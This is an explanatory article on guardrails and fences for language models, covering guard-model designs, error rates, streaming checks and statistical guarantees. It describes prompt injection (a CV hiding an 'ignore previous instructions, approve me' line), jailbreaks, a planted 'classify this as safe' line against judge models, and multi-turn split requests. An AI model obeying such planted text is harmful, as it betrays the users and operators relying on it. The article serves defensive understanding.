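# Guardrails and fences for language models: what they can and cannot guarantee

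## What are guardrails and fences, and what would count as a guarantee?

A guardrail is a component outside a language model that checks the model's input or output against a policy, then passes, blocks or changes the text. The policy defines which text is forbidden, which might include instructions for making weapons or other people's home addresses. For example, an online shop might let its chatbot write freely but use a second program to screen each reply for insults. A fence restricts who may use the system, what they may use it for, which answers it can give and which actions it can take, regardless of what the model produces. The shop would be using a fence if it limited the chatbot to choosing from forty prewritten answers.

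Developers use both guardrails and fences because they cannot rely on a language model to obey an instruction never to do something. This unreliability comes from how the model produces text.

### Sampling and safety training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

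P(answer) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Mark Russinovich and three Microsoft colleagues (2024), writing in the software practitioner magazine ACM Queue, give the example of a model that recalls a fact correctly in 99% of its answers and gets it wrong in the rest. Accuracy can also depend on phrasing, so that the model answers correctly for 99% of the sensible ways to ask the question but not for the others.

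After training a model on very large collections of text, developers train it further to refuse some requests and follow others. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. Other kinds become less likely but not impossible, because the function that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Many applications discard the least likely tokens before each draw, but they rely on the model's own ranking to do so, and that ranking changes with the prompt.

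Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out what follows from this in a simplified setting. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text and a well-behaved one, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where α is the small weight that safety training leaves to the bad source. A prompt shifts the weights, because text that the bad source is more likely to write counts as evidence for that source. For example, if α is 0.001 and each sentence of the prompt is ten times more likely under the bad source, three sentences bring the odds to about even, and five raise the bad source's weight to about 99%. They prove that if the two sources remain distinguishable sentence after sentence, then for any α above zero there are prompts that bring the model's average behaviour arbitrarily close to the bad source's. How well real models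 fit this two-source picture has to be tested, and in the paper's tests Meta's LLaMA models fit it approximately.

People call an input written to make a system produce what its policy forbids a jailbreak.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop types, "Order 4471 still hasn't come. Please cancel it and tell me when I get my money back."

The shop can set fences before any of this reaches the model. It can require a login, or replace the text box with a menu of five buttons. If it keeps the text box, an input guardrail can check the message first. OpenAI's sample code for a customer-support agent includes a "Homework check", a second agent that decides whether the user wants help with maths homework and returns a yes or no with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of documentation for developers, describes two ways to run such a check.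 The main agent can wait for the result, or it can start work at the same time, which avoids a delay for the customer but wastes some computing if the check rejects the message.

The complaint about order 4471 passes the first input guardrail. The shop's software then assembles the prompt from its own instructions, the customer's message, the order record and perhaps some earlier emails. A second input guardrail could check the prompt here, because text from an email reaches the model in the same stream as everything else. A fence could also keep information out of the prompt, so that the assistant cannot copy it into a reply. The ACM Queue article describes an assistant without such a fence, which receives an internal price list to work out a discount and then copies the whole list into its email to the customer.

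The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is structured text that the surrounding software uses to run a function, in this case cancel_order with the number 4471. OpenAI's guardrail library checks for smuggled instructions before and after each tool call by comparing the action with what the user wanted. This check is a guardrail because it makes a judgement. The shop's own code can also refuse any order number that belongs to a different account. That refusal is a fence because it applies regardless of what led the model to make the call. The natural place to enforce such a limit is an action monitor, a component that sees each action before it happens and can stop it. The sample code in OpenAI's documentation also pauses the run until a person approves the cancellation. Human approval is partly a fence, because the run always pauses, and partly a guardrail, because the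 decision depends on a person's judgement.

Finally, the model drafts a reply, and an output guardrail can check the draft for abuse or for another customer's data before it goes out. The shop could instead send a fixed template with the refund date filled in from its database, which would be another fence.

This kind of fence has gaps too. The ACM Queue article mentions a user who jailbroke a customer-service chatbot into awarding him large discounts. If the shop gives the assistant no discount function, the assistant cannot apply such a discount, but it may still promise one in writing.

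Published usage is looser than these definitions. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them, which is close to the sense above. A later survey, *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), treats "guardrails" and "safeguards" as the same thing. Wolf and colleagues use "alignment guardrails" to mean refusals trained into the model itself. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) also counts monitors of an agent's actions as guardrails. "Fence" has no settled meaning in this literature. The distinction between the two words is a convention for clarity, and it is useful because a guardrail fails when it misjudges a text, while a fence fails when someone gets around it or when its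 designer put it in the wrong place.

A guardrail can make two kinds of error: a miss, which lets a forbidden text through, and a false block, which stops a permitted one. As Amer and colleagues point out, a guardrail can avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false blocks by letting everything through, so the rate of one error means little without the other. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) report both rates in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*. They write instructions that turn a general-purpose model into a guardrail. On BIPIA, a public collection of documents with and without planted instructions, one version of their guardrail missed only 2% of the attacks but blocked 42% of the harmless documents.

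### What guardrails have to prevent

The shop's assistant can go wrong by producing forbidden content, obeying instructions that someone hid in data, or stating falsehoods. People expect guardrails to catch all of these, but success at catching one is weak evidence that they will catch the others.

With forbidden content, the harm is in the text, and the user is often the one trying to obtain it. A checker can usually work from the conversation alone, but the boundary between acceptable and forbidden content isn't sharp. Russinovich and his colleagues note that details about a weapon may suit a history lesson but be dangerous in answer to someone else. Researchers measure how often a system fails to block forbidden content by attacking it and counting how often the attack works.

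Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in the material it is processing as if its operator or user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. SQL injection is an older attack, in which a web form passes an attacker's text to a database as a command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the contents of a form as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, because it receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

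In the recruiter's case, the attacker never touches the system and the user is the victim. The planted sentence, "approve this CV for interview", is harmless in itself, and a recruiter could properly type it. It is a problem only because of who wrote it, so a filter for toxic or dangerous content won't catch it. Researchers measure this failure by planting instructions in documents and counting how often the model follows them or the guardrail fails to block them.

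A language model can make false statements without being attacked. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. For example, "Your order is cancelled" is a hallucination if cancel_order never ran, even though the sentence is polite, on topic and free of private data. To catch it, a checker needs the facts, or at least a source to compare the sentence with. Support in a given source is called grounding, but the source may itself be wrong. The ACM Queue article includes a reference to a 2023 paper on prompt injection that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented. The reference looks normal, and a reader has to follow the link, which leads to a paper on astrophysics, to discover the error. The authors deliberately left the entry in, with a note.

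Hallucination rates depend heavily on the task. The same article reported rates from 2%, for some models on short summaries, to 50%, for harder tasks and for fields such as law and healthcare. Developers have since replaced the models behind those 2024 figures, but such a wide range is a reason to distrust any single number. Dong and colleagues include hallucination in what a guardrail may have to control, but they leave out general accuracy, which they regard as a matter for the model rather than the guardrail.

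### What a guarantee promises

Vendors and researchers attach the word "guarantee" to claims of very different strength. The shop might make any of these:

- *Exact guarantee:* "The assistant cannot cancel another customer's order, and this check never stops a customer from cancelling their own, provided that every cancellation goes through it."
- *Statistical guarantee:* "With 90% confidence, our guardrail misses at most 10% of attacks drawn from the same source as the ones we calibrated it on."
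- *Measured success rate:* "Our guardrail stopped 98 of the 100 attacks in our test set."

Amer and colleagues call a guard "sound" if it stops every forbidden item, "permissive" if it passes every permitted one, and "exact" if it does both. An exact guarantee is a proof that a guard is exact under stated assumptions. Such a proof is possible for a list of banned phrases, because a simple program can check a text for all of them in as many steps as the text has characters. The proof covers every possible text, so trying a million variants doesn't help an attacker get a banned phrase through. But an attacker can still express the same idea in words that are not on the list, which the policy as written permits. Similarly, the proof for the cancellation check holds only while there is no other route to the order database. Amer and colleagues also prove that some policies cannot have an exact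 guard.

A statistical guarantee puts a proven upper limit on an error rate for a stated distribution of use. Suppose a guardrail stops all of 22 attacks drawn at random from some source. If its true miss rate were 10% or more, the chance of stopping all 22 would be at most 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, so its owner can claim with 90% confidence that the rate is below 10%. Claiming a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 230 attacks without a miss. Jawad and colleagues use a version of this calculation that allows for some misses. In one procedure, they test twenty candidate prompts and divide the permitted chance of error among them, because with that many candidates one might pass by luck.

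The guarantee depends on the phrase "drawn from the same source", but an adversary does not draw at random. He looks for the misses and uses them again. Jawad and colleagues say that their certificate does not cover adaptive attackers, and that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judging model can void it. They also ran a test, not covered by the certificate, in which the attacker has up to N tries at each example and wins if at least one gets through. If the tries were independent, a miss rate of 2% would give him an 87% chance of success within 100 tries. Their strictest prompt did far better, with a miss rate of at most 7% after 100 tries, so the tries were evidently not independent. A prompt from a standard optimiser with no limit on misses had a miss rate of 37% in the ordinary test and 80% after 40 tries.

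A guarantee may also cover only one type of error. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a method that limits false blocks but gives no assurance about misses. Its guarantee assumes that the legitimate messages in use resemble those in calibration. Even with no attacker involved, a classifier calibrated on legitimate Enron emails with a target of 1% wrongly flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another collection.

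A low average error does not bound the damage either. Amer and colleagues calculate that if a fraction a of uses comes from an adversary who succeeds with probability s, and each success costs at least L, then the expected loss per use is at least a × s × L, however good the guardrail is on ordinary traffic. If one use in a thousand is hostile, half of those succeed and each success costs £10,000, the expected loss is £5 per use, averaged over all uses, including harmless ones.

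A measured success rate describes only the inputs tested. For guardrails, these often come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system. Red-teaming establishes "only the absence of attacks tried", according to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026). Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, all with apparently good test scores, and then looked for gaps without writing any attacks. Such a classifier turns each text into a point in a space of many dimensions and scores the point. The researchers drew boxes around the points for 10,000 known toxic texts and computed the lowest possible score inside each box. For all three classifiers, and in every configuration of boxes, some positions scored as harmless. But the boxes also contain positions that may not match any real sentence, and the method cannot turn a position back into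 text, so nobody knows which of these gaps an attacker could use.

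## How do input and output guardrails work?

Most guardrails compute a score for a text, then apply a rule that turns the score into an action, such as blocking the text if the score is above 0.5. Designs differ in how they compute the score and what information they use.

### Six ways to check a text

The simplest guardrails search for banned words or for patterns written as regular expressions, which describe the form of a piece of text. One for British mobile numbers might match "07" followed by nine more digits. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of guardrails against jailbreaks, points out that such rules are fast and easy to interpret but struggle with attacks that don't fit a known pattern. Because the rules compare only characters, a phone number spelled out in words gets through, and a list that contains "kill" also stops a programmer who asks how to kill a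 frozen process.

Embedding similarity comes closer to comparing meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The guardrail's owner stores the vectors of known bad examples. The guardrail then measures how close each new text's vector v is to a stored vector u, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way. The owner can add a new attack to the store without retraining anything. But texts on the same topic can have similar vectors even when their intents differ, as "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do the police make a bomb safe?" may. The guardrail can also miss an attack that doesn't resemble any stored example.

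A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of permitted and forbidden text. In a simple version it computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b)),

where v is again the vector for the text. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that forbidden examples tend to score near 1 and permitted ones near 0. Meta's Prompt Guard is a larger relative, a network with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that separates attacks from ordinary prompts. A classifier can generalise to wordings that nobody listed, but training fixes its policy. If the shop decides to forbid talk about a competitor's prices, it needs new examples and another round of training.

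The perplexity filter is a statistical check that needs no labelled examples of attacks. It uses a language model to measure how surprising a text is and blocks any text that scores above a limit. The score for a text of n tokens is exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)). The filter is meant to catch jailbreaks that end in computer-generated gibberish. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it let through 62% of those attacks and every attack of eight other kinds.

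In the most flexible design, a second language model receives the written policy and the text and gives a verdict. The owner can change the policy by editing the prompt. Some versions add a step before the verdict. SelfDefend can have the model summarise what the user wants, and GuardReasoner has it write out its reasoning. These models handle context and paraphrase much better than a word list does, but they need far more computing. Their verdicts also depend on how the model interprets the categories, which is why Dong and colleagues say that Llama Guard, an early example, lacks guaranteed reliability. Because the second model processes text that an attacker may have written, a planted instruction such as "classify this as safe" can sway it too.

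The last design uses the guarded model's own internal activations, the vectors that each of its layers computes while it processes a prompt. A small classifier can check these vectors for patterns that accompany jailbreaks. Since the guarded model computes the vectors anyway, the extra work can be small. *Defensive M2S* (2026) reports that LoRA-Guard, which shares knowledge between the guarded model and the guardrail, needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer extra parameters than other guard models. Other methods in this family need more computation because they calculate gradients, which measure how the model's output would change if its inputs or parameters changed slightly. All these methods need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use them. A new model has different activations, so the classifier would need retraining after every upgrade.

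### Llama Guard and its successors

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. *Bielik Guard* (2026) credits it with pioneering the use of instruction-following language models to classify both inputs and outputs, and many later guard models work the same way. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier tools came from online content moderation. Those tools enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish between what a user asks for and what an assistant provides.

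The policy defines six categories, each with a short description of what counts as a violation: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. To get training data, the researchers took the opening messages from a collection of conversations published by Anthropic and had one of Meta's models answer them, sometimes cooperating and sometimes refusing. Meta's red team then labelled each message and each answer as safe or unsafe and gave the category. This produced 13,997 pairs, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for testing. Criminal planning accounts for 3,915 of the messages, while suicide and self-harm accounts for only 89.

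They then trained Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer a four-part prompt. The parts are an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the categories with their descriptions, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The right answer for the user is "safe", and for the assistant it is "unsafe" followed on a new line by the code for criminal planning.

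Since every answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and each of these is a single token, the software can read the score from one step of the model's computation:

score = P(first token is "unsafe" | policy, conversation).

The developer then has to choose a threshold. Suppose the score is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the texts with a score of 0.3 are forbidden. Blocking a text with score s is then a false block with probability 1 − s, and passing it is a miss with probability s. If a false block does harm B and a miss does harm M, blocking does less expected harm whenever s × M > (1 − s) × B, which gives a threshold of B / (B + M). A shop that considers a miss nineteen times as bad as a false block should therefore block everything above 0.05. But training does not ensure that the scores are calibrated, so in practice a developer tries several thresholds on labelled examples and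 compares the errors.

Researchers measure those errors with precision, the share of blocked texts that are forbidden, and recall, the share of forbidden texts that the guardrail blocks. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. Inan and colleagues summarise this trade-off with the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on user messages from its own test set but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations that other researchers had labelled by their own definitions. The first score makes Llama Guard look better than it is, because the same red team applied the same policy to the training and test data.

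Llama Guard can also take a different policy in its prompt. To teach it to use the list of categories it receives, the researchers removed the violated category from some training prompts and changed the correct answer to "safe". On an OpenAI test set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.856.

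Later guard models have used more training data and usually more categories. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Llama Guard 3 sorts text into 14 hazard categories that follow a taxonomy from the industry group MLCommons. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the size and training data of many guard models. The table combines some figures from *TRACE* with figures from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at Alibaba.

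| Guard model | Year | Parameters | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7 billion | 13,997 |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 7 billion | 86,759 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 1 or 8 billion | not given |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | not given |
| NemotronGuard | 2025 | 8 billion | 514,617 |
| GPTSafeGuard | 2025 | 20 billion | not given |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | over 1.19 million |

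A newer or larger guard model isn't necessarily better. In the Qwen team's tests on English prompts, Llama Guard 4 did worse on average than Llama Guard 3. Developers have also begun to build specialised guard models. *UniGuard* (2026) compares its own small model (0.6 billion parameters) with AgentDoG, which checks the whole sequence of an agent's actions, and with PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, which detect violations of policies that the user supplies.

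### Programmable flows

Guard models classify a text. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, also lets a developer specify how a conversation should go. It runs between the user and the language model and follows rules written in a small programming language called Colang.

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages. In the shop, the developer would define a standard phrase such as "ask for refund" and give several example sentences a customer might use to ask for one. When a message arrives, the software uses embeddings to find the most similar examples and puts them in a prompt, which the language model uses to reduce the message to a standard phrase. The software then looks for a flow, a short script that specifies what should follow that phrase. If the flow leads to a prewritten reply, the customer receives exactly that text.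 If there is no flow, the model proposes the next step, and if there is no prewritten reply, the model writes one.

The prewritten reply works like a fence because the model can't alter it, but the user gets that reply only if the model chooses the right standard phrase. Rebedea and colleagues found that some models, including GPT-3.5, invented many variants of the phrases, so they recommend accepting near matches. A request without a flow doesn't stop the conversation. If the developer of a travel assistant has written a flow only for bus tickets, the toolkit relies on the model to make up a similar one for flights. A developer who wants the assistant to sell only bus tickets has to block everything else explicitly.

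The flows also affect speed. In NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, a tutorial that uses GPT-4o mini, a greeting with a flow and prewritten replies took one model call, 0.48 seconds and 524 tokens. A question about the capital of France, which had neither, took three calls, 1.79 seconds and 1,374 tokens. The times and token counts come from single runs, but the number of calls follows from the design.

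Flows can also start other checks. The GitHub page for NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* toolkit describes checks on the user's input, on retrieved documents, and on the inputs and outputs of the developer's own functions. One ready-made check uses a language model to test whether a reply follows from a source text. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety and recommend combining it with a model trained to refuse harmful requests.

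### What happens after a hit

When an output guardrail flags a draft, the software can block it, redact part of it, ask the model for a new one, or escalate the case.

To block a draft, the software usually replaces it with a fixed apology. It should also remove the draft from the conversation history, as a sample flow by Rebedea and colleagues does. Otherwise, the model would receive the forbidden text again with the customer's next message.

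Redaction keeps the rest of the answer, but the guardrail must locate the text to remove. Software can mask a phone number found by a regular expression because the match gives its exact position, but a classifier that computes one score for the whole draft gives no position. Removing a sentence from a set of dangerous instructions may also leave the rest usable.

Regenerating a blocked answer spares the user a refusal, but it gives the guardrail another chance to miss forbidden text. Suppose a share p of drafts breaks the policy, the guardrail misses a share m of those, and it never blocks a permitted draft. With simple blocking, forbidden text reaches the user in p × m of cases. If the software keeps generating independent new drafts until one passes, the share rises to pm / (pm + 1 − p). With a miss rate of 10% and one bad draft in a hundred, both shares are about 0.1%. But if a jailbreak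 makes 90% of drafts bad, forbidden text gets through 9% of the time with blocking and 47% of the time with regeneration. Limiting regeneration to one or two new drafts prevents most of this increase.

Escalation passes the case to a person or a more careful check. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that guard models are especially prone to errors on ambiguous or context-dependent inputs, and recommends against using its own system to replace human oversight completely where the stakes are high. Human review takes minutes or hours, so escalation to a person suits a refund request better than a live chat.

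### Streamed answers

Most chat assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it. An output guardrail that needs the complete answer would make the user wait, so developers check streamed answers in pieces.

NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes how NeMo Guardrails can check output as it streams. The software collects a chunk of, for example, 200 tokens and checks it together with the 50 tokens before it. Smaller chunks reduce the delay but make it easier to miss a violation that spans several of them. In the sample configuration, the user receives each token immediately, while the check waits for the chunk to fill. By the time the guardrail reports a violation, around 150 forbidden words may already be on the screen, and NVIDIA leaves the application to deal with them. *SentGuard* (2026) is more cautious. It checks each sentence as the model finishes it and releases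 only those that pass.

Repeated checks can also waste computation. If a guardrail checks the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens, it processes 32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens for a 1,024-token answer, unless the software saves results from earlier checks.

Stream Qwen3Guard scores each token of an answer as it arrives. It is a separate language model that processes the answer alongside the guarded model. Two small added components use its last layer's vector for the newest token. One computes probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and the other computes the harm category. Training required a label for every token, which human annotators find hard to supply consistently. The Qwen team therefore took answers already labelled unsafe or controversial, cut them off after each token, and had several language models continue from there. The team marked a token as the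 start of the problem if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that point to be unsafe already. The second condition prevents a harmless opening from being labelled unsafe or controversial merely because the models often continued it badly.

A guardrail that checks every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm in a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 39% of harmless 500-token answers would contain at least one false flag. Stream Qwen3Guard acts only after two flagged tokens in a row, which would reduce that to about 0.05% under the same assumption. The real improvement must be smaller, because neighbouring tokens share almost all their context and tend to get similar scores. The StreamGuard system in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) also requires more than a momentary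 signal.

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the guardrail that checks answers as they are generated scores about two points out of 100 lower than the version that sees complete answers, a modest loss of accuracy. In about 86% of 813 test answers, the first token it flagged was in the sentence where human annotators had located the start of the problem. In the rambling text that reasoning models write before they answer, it detected the problem within 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

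### One message or the whole conversation

A guardrail that receives only the latest message can't tell whether "How much of it would I need?" refers to flour or explosives, however accurate it is. Likewise, it can't judge the answer "About two kilos" without seeing the question. Some attackers exploit this by splitting a forbidden request into several harmless-looking ones.

A guardrail that checks the whole conversation has context that a check on a single message lacks, but it may not use that context well. Llama Guard accepts conversations of any length, but Inan and colleagues trained it on opening messages and single replies. Wang and colleagues tested three guardrails that take the conversation into account, and an attack that adapts over several turns succeeded at least 95% of the time against each.

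Longer inputs also take more compute to check. If each of 20 exchanges adds 200 tokens, checking them separately means processing 4,000 tokens, while checking the whole conversation after every exchange means processing 42,000. *Defensive M2S* proposes compressing the conversation before the guard model processes it. This reduces the compute needed, but the guardrail again cannot check anything that the compression leaves out.

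### Cascades, delay and cost

A cascade saves money by using an expensive check only when a cheap one is inconclusive. The software passes texts that the cheap check scores below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper threshold and sends the rest to the expensive check. If the cheap check takes time t₁, the expensive one takes t₂, and a share q of texts needs both, the average delay is t₁ + q × t₂. If t₁ is 20 milliseconds, t₂ is 500 milliseconds and q is 5%, the average delay is 45 milliseconds, but one text in twenty takes 520 milliseconds.

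The second check, which uses more compute, can't catch a forbidden text that it never receives. If 4% of forbidden texts score below the first check's lower threshold, the cascade misses at least that 4%, even if the second check is perfect. Lowering the threshold reduces these misses but sends more harmless texts to the second check. An attacker only needs a text that the first check confidently passes.

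Wang and colleagues measured how much delay thirteen guardrail configurations added to ordinary requests. Most added no more than about half a second. Prompt Guard, SelfDefend and Llama Guard as an input check added almost nothing, while GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, was among the slowest and used the most memory. The same guard model generally caused more delay on outputs than on inputs, since it had to wait for the answer. An input check can save time overall, because the main model doesn't have to answer blocked prompts.

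Running checks in parallel also reduces the delay. The example in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* checks an input for safety and topic at the same time, so the user waits only for the slower check. This doesn't reduce the computation or memory required. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Prompt Guard's parameters take up about 0.17 gigabytes and those of an 8-billion-parameter guard model take up 16 gigabytes, not counting working memory.

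Low delay and memory use can make a guardrail look better than it is. Wang and colleagues averaged two measures of security with delay, memory use and false blocks, giving each equal weight. Prompt Guard ranked first, even though it let through about 60% of the jailbreak attempts.

### From a written policy to labels

Before anyone can train or test a classifier, people have to label thousands of examples according to the policy, and vague wording leads to errors at this step. Suppose the shop forbids "insults", and a draft reply quotes a customer's own rude review back to him. If only half the labellers count that as an insult, the classifier receives contradictory examples and can't match both groups' labels.

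Precise rules can also lead to labelling errors. Under the Llama Guard policy, any reply to someone who expresses an intention to self-harm is a violation if it lacks links to health resources, "even if entirely supportive". A labeller who forgets this clause will label a supportive reply without links as safe, and a guardrail trained on that label will learn the error.

Language models now write and label many of the examples used to train guardrail classifiers. For Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team divided its policy into fine categories, collected a few prompts for each and had language models write more. The team paired forbidden prompts with permitted ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to react to the phrase "how to make". Models with safety training rarely write forbidden answers, so the team used a model without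 it to produce them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. Measured against human labels, the labels they chose had an F1 score above 0.9, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If precision and recall were both exactly 0.9, one in ten forbidden examples would be labelled safe, and one in ten examples labelled forbidden would be harmless.

Public collections of labelled text have similar problems. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a commercial guardrail trained on many of these collections combined. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rechecked the labels, and people checked samples of the results. Gemini's labels differed from about 21% of the original labels for text. Of those changes, 9,738 were from forbidden to permitted and only 341 were from permitted to forbidden. The paper attributes the differences to original labels that relied on keywords and ignored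 context. Gemini can also be wrong, so the 21% is a rate of disagreement and not a measured error rate.

The Qwen team tried to make the disagreement explicit. It found that doubling the share of safe examples in training made a classifier pass borderline texts it had previously blocked. So it split the data into halves, trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier on each half, and used them to label the other half. It labeled a text "controversial" when the two classifiers disagreed. The finished guardrail has a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as forbidden, and a loose mode, which permits them.

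The strict and loose modes differ only in how they treat controversial texts, but the choice between them greatly affects the scores. On Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score of 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, the same model scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The Qwen team suggests that some test sets permit borderline prompts because the main model is expected to answer them safely, while others require such prompts to be blocked.

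The team reports an average of 90.0 for this model over seven sets of English prompts, but it used whichever mode scored better on each set. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older model. A company using the model can't choose the mode after seeing the scores, so it has to label a sample of its own traffic, by its own policy, to find out which mode fits.

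## How often do guardrails err in ordinary use?

Some guardrails wrongly block one harmless prompt in a thousand, and others block more than one in ten. Misses are harder to count, because forbidden requests are rare in ordinary use and the ones that get through leave no record.

### Measured error rates

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the guardrails of three large cloud platforms without naming them. In tests finished before 10 March 2025, the researchers set every filter to its strictest level and sent 1,000 harmless prompts to each platform. The first platform's input guardrail blocked one prompt, the second's blocked six and the third's blocked 131. Of those 131, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests to review code. The output guardrails wrongly blocked two answers on the second platform and none on the others.

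Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells AI security products, and other comparisons come from companies that make guardrails. In *PGuard* (2026), a group at Alibaba tests its own guardrail against several others. The table gives the percentage of prompts that five of those other guardrails blocked. XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones, Alpaca contains plain instructions, and WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot.

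| Guard model | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (complete text) | 12.88 | 7.71 | 0.43 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3Guard (streaming) | 10.46 | 4.50 | 0.39 | 9.95 |
| WildGuard | 1.07 | 8.64 | 0.62 | 5.47 |
| PolyGuard | 3.82 | 8.72 | 0.55 | 14.98 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 10.32 |

All five guardrails blocked almost none of the harmless prompts in Alpaca, but they blocked WildChat prompts between 9 and 43 times as often. The Alibaba group counts all of WildChat as harmless, but real users sometimes ask for forbidden things, so some of those blocks may be correct. The group also ran both versions of Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which raises their block rates.

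WildGuard did best on XSTest and YuFeng-XGuard on OR-Bench, so the best guardrail depends on which of the two sets of difficult prompts is used. Small samples add to the uncertainty. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), only 250 of the 450 prompts in XSTest are safe. A guardrail that allowed all 250 could still have a false block rate as high as 1.2% on prompts of that kind, at 95% confidence.

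*TRACE* compares 18 guard models on both misses and false blocks. PolyGuard-8B was one of the more balanced, missing 9.58% of forbidden prompts and wrongly blocking 9.11% of permitted ones. The ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 had much higher rates of false blocks than of misses. Some of the requests in *TRACE* are disguised, so miss rates on plain ones may be lower.

### Fewer misses or fewer false blocks

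Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that a guardrail can't reduce misses without a cost elsewhere. They define three quantities:

- *Residual risk* is the guardrail's miss rate.
- *Utility impact* is E[U(y) − U(y′)], the average loss of usefulness, where y is the model's draft, y′ is what the guardrail leaves of it, and U scores how useful a text is for the application.
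- *Usability loss* combines the false block rate with the delay that the guardrail adds.

Their hypothesis is that any attempt to minimise residual risk must increase at least one of the other two.

They report F1 scores rather than error rates, but a reader can convert them. If every text in a test set is harmless and the guardrail passes a fraction a of them, its "harmless" verdict has a precision of 1 and a recall of a, so F1 = 2a / (1 + a) and a = F1 / (2 − F1). The same formula gives the fraction caught when every text is harmful.

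In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught about 86% of SAGE, a synthetic set of harmful requests, but also blocked about 94% of a popular collection of harmless prompts. Many of the harmless prompts ask the model to play a role, such as a travel guide, and Bedrock may have blocked them because jailbreaks often use role-play too. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety allowed 99% of the same harmless prompts but caught about 0.5% of SAGE. These large differences may come from the guardrails' settings as much as from their classifiers. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose guardrail they include and rate favourably.

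They tested a single model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a guardrail with three different instruction prompts. These tests are more informative because no vendor gains from the result. The converted rates below assume that every prompt in PHTest, a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, is permitted and that every prompt in SAGE is forbidden.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.0 Flash | False blocks on PHTest | Misses on SAGE |
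|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden categories | 7% | 14% |
| Definitions and examples for each category | 8% | 6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 30% | 3% |

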